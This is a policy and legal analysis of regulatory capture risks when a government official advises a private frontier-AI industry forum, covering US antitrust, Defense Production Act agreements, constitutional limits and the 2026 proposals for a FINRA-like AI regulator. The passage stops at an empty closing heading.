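*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as comments from businesses. So companies weren't overwhelming officials with technical evidence in these comments. But their main advantage is probably the data they never submit, which a study of submissions can't detect. At a forum, a log of what the official requested, what she received and how long it took would help show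 whether companies were withholding data.

The prospect of a job can also win over an adviser, since an official who hopes to work for an AI company has a reason not to annoy it. Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) listed 98 former senior officials who had joined the AI industry by August 3. The advocacy group's count soon passed 100, including 22 people at OpenAI, the most at any company it tracks.

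The list names many people, but it doesn't show that any of them went easy on a future employer. It covers only departures from government under one administration, counts chipmakers, investors and consultants as part of the AI industry, and omits the number of officials who went elsewhere. The group acknowledges that some of those listed may have wanted to stay in government but lost that chance when the Trump administration cut the civil service.

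*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of capture in 100 news articles and found ten cases of people moving between government and industry: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of them, an official still had a stake in a company while in office. Such moves appeared in 24 percent of the 25 articles drawn from the researchers' own collection, but in only 5 percent of the 75 sampled from Reuters. The Reuters figure is the better guide to how often these moves make the news, though neither figure measures how often they happen or how they affect policy.

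The experts interviewed in 2024 disagreed about whether the revolving door mattered yet. One compared AI to the young nuclear industry of the 1950s, because few credible experts were free of both industry ties and interest in an industry job. The officials who would be most useful to a forum are also the ones AI companies most want to hire, and a long ban on industry jobs would make it harder for an agency like CAISI to recruit them. A milder rule would require officials to disclose any talks about an industry job and stay away from the forum while those talks last.

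An adviser may also adopt the companies' point of view without expecting any reward. No interviewee thought that officials had begun to identify with the AI industry, as some scholars believe US financial regulators did with banks. But one said that elected officials liked to be close to "the cool tech CEO". Another said that executives who opposed regulation dismissed experts outside the industry as outdated and promoted "the builders" as the people who really understood AI.

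Some sympathy for the industry can be useful. Reiss (2012) argues that close ties between regulators and an industry can serve the public, for example by helping regulators avoid unintended harm, but that whether they do is an empirical question. *Tripartism* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1991) gives a model that helps show how much sympathy is too much.

In the model, an agency can enforce its rules flexibly or harshly, and a company can follow their spirit or evade them. In an example with invented payoffs, each side gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Officials give the company's payoff a weight of α and their agency's payoff a weight of 1 − α.

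When the company is cooperating, switching to harsh enforcement raises the agency's payoff by 1 and lowers the company's by 3. Officials who give the company's payoff a weight of α and the agency's a weight of 1 − α are tempted to switch only if (1 − α) − 3α is positive, which means α is below 0.25. When the company is evading the rules, the same switch raises the agency's payoff by 2 and lowers the company's by 2. Officials will punish the evasion only if 2(1 − α) − 2α is positive, which means α is below 0.5. So officials whose α is between 0.25 and 0.5 leave a cooperating company alone but punish an evading one, and officials whose α is above 0.5 don't punish either.

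Ayres and Braithwaite can therefore conclude that some capture is desirable. A forum's adviser can object but can't punish anyone. If she stops objecting even when a company breaks a commitment she once asked for, she has probably become too sympathetic to the company.

Agencies can limit capture by rotating staff or overseeing several industries, although Ayres and Braithwaite warn that both steps make cooperation harder. Moss and Carpenter note in their book's conclusion that agencies devoted to a single industry have become much less common. CAISI is close to being a single-industry agency, and an expert on frontier models can't easily swap jobs with someone from food safety.

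### The official as a sign of approval

Companies can benefit from an official's presence on a forum even if they don't win her over. The forum could adopt a weak standard despite her objection and describe it as "developed with government input". Its members could then tell legislators that a law would only duplicate the standard. If her objection is confidential, the legislators won't know that she disagreed.

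In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president in a letter not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator. The commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, he wrote, but the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Writers on capture have quoted the letter ever since. Carpenter and Moss point out that it records what one interested lawyer expected and does not prove that the commission went on to serve the railroads.

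For AI, the evidence is indirect. No government has a seat on the Frontier Model Forum's board, so nobody has yet been able to observe companies using such a seat to steer oversight toward voluntary standards. Some of the experts who spoke to Wei and colleagues feared that companies' own safety policies and voluntary commitments were setting the agenda for regulation. Yew and Judge, as summarized by Tran and colleagues, argue that technical claims about AI safety can divert oversight toward voluntary standards that favor AI companies, though such standards can also serve as the first draft of a law.

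A duty to respond might make the problem worse. Tran and colleagues cite a study by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. When agencies cited a public comment, they made no related change to the binding text about two-thirds of the time. According to Love, agencies acknowledge comments partly to build a record that will stand up in court. An AI forum could build up a record of polite replies to its government adviser for a similar purpose.

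Outsiders could detect this only by comparing the official's advice with the final standard, and both with what the companies tell legislators. The simplest protection would be to let her publish a short dissent. A forum could also bar its members from calling a standard "government-backed" without her agency's written consent.

### Pressure without public reasons

Governments can also capture a private body, using it to get results that officials could not lawfully or openly impose. Suppose an official tells a forum meeting that her agency would like AI models to refuse questions about a surveillance program. The forum adds this to its "best practices", and every member adopts it. Users see only a company policy, and the government's part in it is hard to challenge because no official has signed an order. Civil society groups raised a similar fear about GIFCT in 2020.

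There is little research on how often advisers and forums are captured. *Participation in a New Regulatory Paradigm*, a paper on a proposed trade agreement between the United States and the European Union, warns that cooperative arrangements can entrench the power of participating regulators, largely free of constitutional limits at home, but it does not measure how often this happens.

In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over the limits on using the company's technology in classified settings, and in April the dispute was still in court, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). The public could follow the dispute because Anthropic refused to give way and both sides had to explain themselves. If the Pentagon had instead persuaded an industry forum to declare such limits bad practice, a company that wanted to keep them would have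 had to oppose its competitors as well as the government, probably in private.

The NSA's request to pause cryptography research is harder to classify. It had a good public purpose, which the companies shared. Calling it capture by government would require evidence that the request went further than that purpose required, or that officials chose a private channel to avoid legal limits. The press reports don't settle either point. A dated record of every government request to a forum, published after a fixed delay, would make such cases easier to judge.

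### Standards that burden rivals

A large company can propose its existing practice as an industry standard. The standard then costs the company nothing extra, while its rivals have to spend money to comply. The former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues thought that some large companies supported regulation for this reason. Even if a standard cost every developer the same $20 million a year, it would take 0.1 percent of a large company's $20 billion revenue and half of a startup's $40 million revenue. An official who backed the standard out of sincere concern for safety would still make it harder for the startup to object.

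Economists have looked for this effect in older industries. Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1987 that US workplace safety and environmental rules burdened small firms and industries in Southern states more heavily, and called this "predation". W. Kip Viscusi noted in 1992 that large firms stopped asking for changes to cotton dust limits once they had met them, presumably because the cost of compliance kept newcomers out.

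Carpenter and Moss think both inferences are too quick. A rule may survive because it is hard to change, or because the public likes it. They also quote the economist Roger Noll, who warned that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners is virtually certain to find some.

Only three of the 17 interviews in 2024 mentioned companies using AI policy against competitors. One economist said that regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a single training run cost a billion dollars. That may be true for companies trying to build the largest models, but a forum's standard could also apply to smaller developers who adapt existing models.

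A powerful state could use a forum in the same way. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum are American. If the US government were its only official adviser, it could press for standards that foreign developers would struggle to meet, such as tests that only American laboratories may run. ICANN's 60 percent rule offers some protection, because advice loses its extra weight if any government formally objects. This safeguard would not work in a forum with only one government adviser, because no other government could object.

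Outsiders with good data may spot such behavior, as two academics did when they studied Nasdaq dealers' quotes. For an AI standard, the useful data would be who proposed each requirement, what it costs members and nonmembers, and how much safety it adds. A requirement that closely matches one member's existing practice and adds little safety would deserve suspicion, but it would not prove intent.

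### Adding a third party

Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a remedy they called tripartism, in which a public-interest group joins the regulator and the company. The group gets all the information the regulator has, a seat at negotiations between the two, and the same power as the regulator to sue the company. If the regulator becomes too friendly with the company or too lazy, the group can act without it.

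A voluntary AI forum has no law for the group to enforce, so the third power would have to become a right to complain, perhaps to an independent reviewer who must publish an answer. That right would probably matter a good deal. GIFCT's advisory committee had a seat and got some of the board's papers, but it had nowhere to complain when the companies left it out of hiring a director.

Companies could capture these groups too, perhaps more easily than they could capture a government agency. *Self-interest and responsive regulation* argues that Ayres and Braithwaite take too lightly the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence, and that their proposals are therefore unlikely to help the public. According to Wei and colleagues, academic AI researchers often depend on companies for funding and computing power. A watchdog that wanted to run its own tests on frontier models would have similar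 needs.

Ayres and Braithwaite reply that the group's position should be open to challenge. If the group becomes too lenient with companies, other groups can expose it and try to take its seat. A company would then have to win over the current group and every plausible replacement.

Ayres and Braithwaite give an example from one author's time at the Australian Federation of Consumer Organizations in the early 1980s. The federation could afford to staff only about 50 of the country's standards committees at a time. It sometimes declined a seat "for the time being" but asked for the drafts and minutes. They write that the national standards body kept telling the federation about committees that mattered to consumers because it expected trouble if the federation found out later. The possibility of the federation joining was enough to keep it informed. This is a participant's anecdote, but it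 shows that a watchdog can have some effect without attending every meeting.

The reply is weaker for an AI forum that meets in secret, because rival groups can't expose a failure they never see. One solution would be to give the adviser's seat a fixed term and let each new holder read their predecessor's full record.

Someone also has to choose the group, and if the companies do, they will be tempted to pick a friendly one. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss having political parties name their preferred groups in election platforms, or giving every citizen a voucher to assign to a group. Both seem too elaborate for filling one seat, and nomination by a legislature might be enough. Ayres and Braithwaite describe their case as purely theoretical and ask others to find out where it holds. Their later book, *Responsive Regulation* (1992), presents tripartism as one option among several, because they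 do not think any single arrangement suits every industry.

### Whether an adviser is worth capturing

Companies spend heavily to influence officials who can make decisions. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), published by the advocacy group Public Citizen, found that 3,570 federal lobbyists worked on AI issues at least once in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022. That was 26 percent of all federal lobbyists, although many spent only part of their time on AI. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). These figures measure effort, not success, but they suggest where companies think influence is worth paying for.

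An adviser is a poor target for capture if the aim is to change a forum's rules, because the companies on its board can already outvote her. She would also attract less pressure from outside the AI industry than a central regulator would. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that such a regulator would face lobbying from groups whose livelihoods AI threatens, including lawyers, health care businesses and media companies. These groups would have little reason to lobby someone who can only advise.

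On the other hand, far fewer people would be watching the government adviser. Federal auditors review the SEC's supervision of FINRA every three years, but a confidential forum might have no one to check what its adviser said or failed to say. Companies do use less visible channels. Tanglis and O'Grady report that data center companies have increasingly turned to the consultations around FERC, the federal energy regulator, which do not appear in lobbying records. A consulting firm run by a former FERC chairman represents the companies' coalition in one of these consultations.

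Companies might also want an adviser's apparent approval and her reports to her own government. If she tells her agency that the forum is working well, officials who do have legal powers may decide not to use them. She is therefore a good target for a company that wants no rules at all, but not for one that wants a particular rule. Avoiding rules seems the more relevant aim in AI, given that the experts interviewed in 2024 worried most about weak regulation or none.

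A government adviser might also be easy to win over, because a small agency may have only one or two people who understand the forum's work, and a single job offer could remove half of that knowledge. Sending officials from two agencies would make this harder, since a company would have to win over both, and each could notice if the other stopped objecting.

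## What US law allows officials to do inside a private body

US law allows federal officials to vote, chair committees and sometimes sit on the board in many private standards bodies, as well as give advice. It would not require an AI forum to limit the government to an advisory seat. Antitrust law and the Constitution would limit the forum more than the rules on participation do.

### Voting and board seats

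The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires agencies to take part in private standards work when that serves the public interest and fits their missions and budgets. The White House's Office of Management and Budget gives the instructions in Circular A-119, last revised in January 2016 (OMB, 2016). Under the circular, an agency's authorized representative should participate "on an equal basis with other members". She may vote at every stage unless a law or her own agency forbids it, and she may chair a committee if the members choose her.

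The previous version, OMB's *Circular No. A-119 Revised* (1998), barred officials from dominating a standards body or taking part in its internal management, including the choice of salaried officers. The ban on involvement in management would have kept an American official out of a dispute like the one over GIFCT's executive director. The participation section of the 2016 version drops both bans, although officials must still avoid undue influence and the appearance of it.

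The circular defines a consensus standards body by five features: openness, balance, due process, an appeals process and decisions by consensus. Balance means a broad range of parties take part and no single interest dominates. The Frontier Model Forum would probably not meet that requirement, because its board consists of member companies' representatives. Officials could still attend, but the duty to participate would not apply, and their agency would need authority from another law.

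OMB's position is that participation does not imply endorsement. The circular also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

A board seat raises a further problem under section 208 of the federal criminal code. The section makes it a crime for executive branch employees to work on certain government matters that affect their own finances or those of any organization they serve as directors. In 1996 the Justice Department concluded that this generally barred officials from serving on outside boards, even when their agencies had sent them. Two years later it allowed them to serve on boards that play an integral part in setting standards, because Congress had told agencies to take an active role in that work. In 2013 the Office of Government Ethics exempted officials who serve on a nonprofit's board in their official capacity.

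Section 208 probably no longer rules out a government director at a nonprofit like the Forum, but directors owe loyalty to the organization they serve. If a proposed standard would protect the public but cause two members to leave and stop paying fees, a government director might have a duty to the organization to vote against it and a duty to the public to vote for it. An adviser has no such duty to the organization, which is a good legal reason to prefer an advisory seat.

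Section 208 still covers an adviser's own shares and any company with which she is negotiating a job. She would have to stay out of official work on particular matters that affect that company's finances, probably including a standard aimed at a handful of developers. Federal law already provides some of the protection a forum might want against the revolving door.

### Why an official's presence does not make an agreement lawful

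*Governing AI Without Agencies*, a law article on self-regulatory organizations, treats antitrust as the main legal limit on private AI governance. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harms. A few kinds are automatically illegal, including agreements to fix prices or limit output.

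In the mid-1930s, major oil companies in the Midwest bought surplus gasoline from small refiners to keep prices from falling. At trial they argued that federal officials had known about the buying and encouraged it. The Supreme Court rejected this defense in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940). Officials who "winked at" the programs could not make them legal, because Congress had provided a formal way to approve such programs and the companies had not used it. Likewise, an official's tacit approval could not protect six AI developers who agreed to delay their models.

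Much depends on what the companies agree to do. Sharing a working jailbreak so that everyone can block it does little obvious harm to competition. Delaying products is much riskier. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, compares several ways to pause work on models that fail a safety test:

- Each developer decides alone. There is no agreement, so there is little antitrust risk.
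- Each developer signs a separate contract with a common auditor, who can trigger a pause. This is easier to defend than a direct deal, but one company's failed test still holds back another's product.
- The developers promise one another to pause. A court could condemn this automatically as a limit on output.

Unfortunately, the promises, inspections and penalties that would make a pause effective would also help prove that the companies had an agreement.

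An official's advice could lead developers to make separate decisions or to form an agreement. If she recommends holding new models back for 60 days and each developer decides for itself, they have probably not agreed to anything, but they probably have if they promise one another in front of her that they will all comply. The NSA's request to pause cryptography research would pose less antitrust risk if each lab answered it separately.

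A good motive may not protect an agreement from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was too dangerous. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Felstead warned that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even useful joint testing and information sharing. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on people who are not their customers. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general who can sue whatever federal officials decide.

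A government can change how antitrust law applies to a private body if it has the power to make decisions, but an adviser's recommendation does not have this effect. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court found the exchange's fixed commissions immune from antitrust law because Congress had given the SEC direct power over them. Felstead similarly points out that developers who stopped work because a statute required it would not be conspiring.

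Congress has also given standards bodies partial protection from antitrust liability. Under a 2004 law, courts judge their standards work by the rule of reason, and a body that notifies the government in time faces only single damages. The law takes its definition of a standards body from Circular A-119, so a forum run by six companies might not qualify. Even if it did, its protection would not cover the companies that take part.

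### Agreements under the Defense Production Act

The strongest protection in existing law is probably section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950. It lets competitors cooperate under a "voluntary agreement" if the president finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense or preparedness. The government must sponsor the agreement and follow a set procedure:

1. A Senate-confirmed official consults the attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and gets the attorney general's approval, before opening talks with companies.
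2. The sponsor chairs the meetings at which the companies develop the agreement. Representatives of the attorney general and the FTC attend. The sponsor publishes a notice at least seven days ahead and keeps a verbatim transcript. The public can attend unless the subject is one that the law allows officials to discuss in private, such as classified information.
3. The sponsor certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary. The attorney general must also find that no arrangement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve its purpose.
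4. The attorney general and the FTC monitor the agreement once it takes effect. The attorney general can change or end it, and it expires after five years unless officials renew it.

In return, the companies get a defense against federal and state antitrust claims, including private lawsuits, for what they do under the agreement. They must prove they kept to its terms, and they lose the defense if they acted for the purpose of breaking antitrust law.

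The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure in 2020 to let companies coordinate the manufacture and distribution of medical supplies during the pandemic. The procedure could also cover responses to AI-assisted cyberattacks on hospitals or the power grid, since the Act's definition of national defense includes protecting critical infrastructure. A general slowdown in AI development would be harder to fit within that definition.

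Either way, officials would chair the meetings, approve the text and be able to end the arrangement. An AI forum that wanted this protection would have to give up some of the control that companies keep when officials only advise.

### The waiver request and the subscribers' lawsuit

Under the Defense Production Act, companies get protection only if officials take part. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on September 12, 2026, urging AI companies to slow down together. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, he wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" but said officials would not need to take part. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption before starting work.

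A federal agency could not remove the legal risk by itself. The Justice Department can issue a "business review letter" saying that it does not intend to challenge a proposed arrangement, but customers and state governments could still sue. Only an act of Congress or an existing statutory defense such as section 708 could bar their claims.

Six days after the essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in Northern California. They want to represent a nationwide class of paying users. They allege that the companies' leaders struck a deal when they publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day he made them, and that slower progress makes subscriptions worth less. They do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI,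 SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Antitrust law generally protects joint lobbying.

The plaintiffs will probably struggle most to show that there was an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just competitors behaving alike. The subscribers can point to public replies made on the same day, but a chief executive can agree with an essay without promising to act on it. No court seems to have ruled on their claims by early December 2026.

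The waiver had a cool reception in Washington. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration called a bid for a broad exemption "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse.

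Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support narrower protection through a bill to keep antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. Senators also tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies to the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

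In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presented antitrust experts' views on whether an agreement to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that agencies should weigh safety against lost competition at all, and cited the engineers' case. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the panel, so the answers are more useful as arguments than as evidence of what the profession thinks.

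The Justice Department and the FTC are updating their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies to include safe harbors for AI safety and cybersecurity. A forum could use such guidelines to learn which meetings federal enforcers consider harmless, but they would not bind the court hearing the subscribers' case.

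### When private rules become binding

The Constitution limits Congress's ability to give government power to a private body without a public agency in control. Lawyers call this the private nondelegation doctrine. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners' representatives set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later, it upheld a new coal law that let industry boards propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change.

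FINRA's defenders rely on the same kind of supervision by the SEC, but under FINRA's fast-track procedure, an expulsion could take effect before the SEC reviewed it. A brokerage that has to close may not survive long enough to win an appeal. Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Utah, sued after FINRA tried to expel it this way. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington found that Alpine would probably win its challenge to the lack of prior review, and it barred FINRA from expelling the firm before the SEC reviewed the decision. But the court let FINRA continue its case against Alpine and did not decide whether FINRA itself is constitutional. The Supreme Court declined to hear the dispute in June 2025.

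That same month, the Supreme Court was fairly permissive toward private bodies that only advise. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* concerned a private company that helps run a fund for phone and internet service. The company projects how much money the fund needs, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses the projections to set what telecom companies pay. The Court upheld the arrangement because the FCC made the decisions, even though the projections can take effect if the commission does nothing for 14 days.

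The Court then told three appeals courts to reconsider their rulings on a private horse racing authority that the FTC supervises. One of those courts had struck down the original law in 2022, partly because the FTC could not change the authority's rules. After Congress gave the FTC that power, the same court accepted the rulemaking arrangement. If that distinction survives reconsideration, an AI regulator built like NERC, whose supervising agency cannot rewrite a standard, would be more exposed to legal challenge than one built like FINRA.

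A voluntary AI forum with a government adviser avoids the problem because it has no government power to misuse. A developer that rejects the forum's standards might lose its membership but would not break the law. The companies can make the final decision as long as that decision does not legally bind anyone who has not agreed to it.

If Congress banned the release of any frontier model that failed the forum's latest standard, however, the member companies could change their rivals' legal duties by tightening the standard, and the official in the forum could only object. That would closely resemble the coal law that the Supreme Court struck down in 1936. An agency could avoid this by reviewing one version of the standard and adopting it as its own rule, if it had the legal authority. It could also require the standard in government contracts, which would bind only companies that wanted the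 business. *Governing AI Without Agencies* recommends tying benchmarks to government purchasing.

Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, written for the Washington Legal Foundation, a legal advocacy group, makes the broader objection that Congress cannot copy FINRA for AI because FINRA is already unconstitutional. His argument rests on the Appointments Clause, which governs how people who wield significant federal power get their positions. FINRA's examiners and rule writers enforce federal law but are not appointed that way. More SEC review would not resolve the objection, which is about who does the work as well as who checks it. The foundation made the same argument in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. The usual reply is that FINRA's staff hold private jobs, not federal offices, and the court in *Alpine* left the question open.

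According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), Frazier sees a serious case for giving private experts substantial regulatory authority, since the government has limited AI expertise and slow procedures. But he warns that supporters of a FINRA for AI may not fully acknowledge the constitutional barriers or the past failures of audited self-regulation. The government's lack of expertise also weakens the usual constitutional defense, which depends on an agency being in real control.

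The White House's control over supervising agencies has also grown. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce notes that the Supreme Court has overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that let Congress protect members of independent commissions from being fired at will. Greater presidential control makes a supervising agency more accountable to an elected official, but also makes it easier for a president to use a private regulator for political ends.

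### When advice becomes coercion

Officials may criticize a company and try to persuade it, but they may not threaten it with government punishment to make it suppress someone else's speech. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, urged insurers and banks to reconsider their ties to the National Rifle Association (NRA). According to the NRA, she also told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would go easy on unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation.

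Courts consider an official's words and tone, her power over the company, whether the company took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences. A CAISI scientist who says AI models should refuse certain questions is probably giving an opinion. The same statement is more likely to count as a threat if it comes from someone who can block the company's exports, especially if she mentions a pending investigation. A court could find that she made a threat even if it wasn't explicit.

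Companies listened to the SEC's observer at the accounting task force largely because SEC staff could challenge their accounts. That kind of power makes advice more effective, but it would also make a court more suspicious of advice about speech. Officials can still warn companies that they will enforce a valid law against unsafe conduct.

People who lose access to speech may find it hard to win in court. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users accused federal officials of pressuring platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing to sue, largely because they had not adequately linked the platforms' decisions to the officials. Someone whose AI model refused a question under a forum's "best practices" would face the same difficulty, especially if the forum met in secret. An appeals court later granted Vullo immunity from damages because it thought the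 law had not been clear enough when she acted.

### When the forum itself becomes a state actor

Government involvement can also turn a private body into what courts call a state actor, which has to respect constitutional rights such as free speech and due process. This takes much more than advice. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), a case about nursing homes, the Supreme Court held that a government is responsible for a private decision only if it coerced the decision or encouraged it so strongly that the law should treat the choice as the government's own. Merely approving of the decision does not make the government responsible for it.

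In *O'Handley v. Weber* (2023), a federal appeals court applied similar reasoning to California officials who had flagged a user's post to Twitter. Twitter remained free to disagree and acted under its own rules, so the court treated its decision as private action. An AI forum that considered an official's request and then decided for itself would be in much the same position.

Government control of an organization can also affect whether courts treat it as part of the government. The Supreme Court treated the passenger railroad Amtrak that way in *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), because a federal law had created it to serve public goals and the government kept the power to appoint most of its board. In *Brentwood Academy* (2001), the Court treated a school athletic association as a state actor because public schools made up 84 percent of its members and state officials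 were closely involved in running it. One adviser at an AI forum would fall far short of the government involvement in either case. Courts have generally refused to treat even FINRA as a state actor, despite the SEC's power over its rules.

The main legal questions therefore depend on the government's role:

| Government's role | Main legal questions |
|---|---|
| Informal contact or observer | Do the companies make an unlawful agreement? Do officials use threats to suppress speech? |
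| Adviser, with or without a right to a reply | The same questions, plus whether the adviser has a financial interest in a member or is negotiating a job there |
| Voting member or director | Does the agency have authority to take the seat? Can a director serve both the forum and the public? |
| Sponsor of a Defense Production Act agreement | Is there a qualifying threat to national defense? Have the companies kept to the agreement's terms? |
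| Approver of binding rules | Does the agency control the rules and punishments? Who must appoint the people who enforce them? |
| Controller of the board or of a particular decision | Has the private body become a state actor? |

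## Proposals for frontier AI, and whether an advisory seat would help

Most of the 2026 proposals for a frontier AI body would let a federal agency approve its rules or stop a model's release, which is far more power than an advisory seat would give. None had taken effect by early December. The plan that seemed closest to launching, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), came from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and gave the government no oversight role.

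### Who would decide under each proposal

In April, Thomas (2026) proposed an AI counterpart to FINRA in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, argued that competition puts cautious developers at a disadvantage, because a company that tests for longer releases its models later and may lose customers and investors. If every developer had to join one body and obey its rules, he argued, none would lose out by being careful. He called the Frontier Model Forum a "proto-SRO" that lacked legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight.

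Three months later, Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026) added detail to his proposal and changed parts of it. The April version gave every member company a board seat. In the July version, developers elect a few governors, and independent governors outnumber them by two or three. Funding comes from a levy on providers of computing power instead of fees from developers. Thomas would also build the supervisor out of CAISI instead of creating a new agency. The supervisor could order the private body to propose a rule by a deadline, as FERC can with NERC, and write the rule itself if the response was inadequate.

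Thomas relies on the private board for independence because presidents can now fire the heads of nearly all federal agencies. A president could replace the supervisor but not the board's members.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal AI governance in June. According to Thomas, Google adopted FINRA's structure under the name "FARO", Anthropic would use developers' finances to decide which ones to cover, and OpenAI regards CAISI as having the core expertise to build on. On July 14 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a personal essay proposing an industry-funded standards body. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that companies would at first submit models voluntarily, at least 30 days before release, and that testing could become compulsory once it had proved effective.

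Days later, Bloomberg reported on a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Under the plan, the new regulator would report to the SEC, and AI companies and Wall Street firms would have a larger part in setting safety standards (*US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, carried by Claims Journal, 2026).

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would require the largest AI developers to each retain a private verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The requirement would apply to developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The verifier could see the company's unredacted records at any time. It could not stop a model itself, but if it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce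 Secretary, who could stop it.

| Proposal | Writes the rules | Approves them | Board | Pays | Enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, July | Private body | Supervising agency | Independent majority, plus elected industry governors | Computing providers | Private body, with the agency as backup |
| Google's FARO | Private body | Federal supervisor | Unclear | Industry, if it copies FINRA | Unclear |
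| Hassabis | Standards body, with federal help on security tests | Unclear | Technical experts, open-source representatives and presumably AI companies | AI companies | Nobody at first |
| Bessent plan | AI and financial firms take part | Perhaps the SEC | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic and OpenAI frameworks | Unclear | Unclear | Apparently no FINRA-style board | Unclear | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce sets minimum requirements, and developers write their own frameworks | Nobody in advance | None | Developers pay their verifiers | Federal and state attorneys general, and Commerce in emergencies |
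| SAFA | Companies' own body | Nobody outside it | Undecided | Presumably the companies | Undecided |

The table has many gaps partly because, as Thomas complained, the proposals said little about how their institutions would work. He found that enforcement was the least developed part.

Thomas's plan and the FRONTIER Act clearly give the government decision-making power. The FARO would too if it followed FINRA closely, and the Bessent plan probably would. Under Hassabis's plan, officials could only advise at first, because nobody could stop a company that declined to submit its model. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting that way but wanted a precise timetable for making the system mandatory.

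A framework from June, which may be OpenAI's, would give officials compulsory access to frontier models. CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. CAISI would learn a great deal about the models it had time to test, but its role would still be advisory. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes the framework.

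Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, recommends a smaller government power, modeled on one in international accounting. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board that writes international accounting standards, but not the standards themselves. This would be hard to copy at the Forum because its directors are company representatives. An official would be vetoing a company's choice of its own delegate unless the Forum first created independent seats.

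### What became of the proposals

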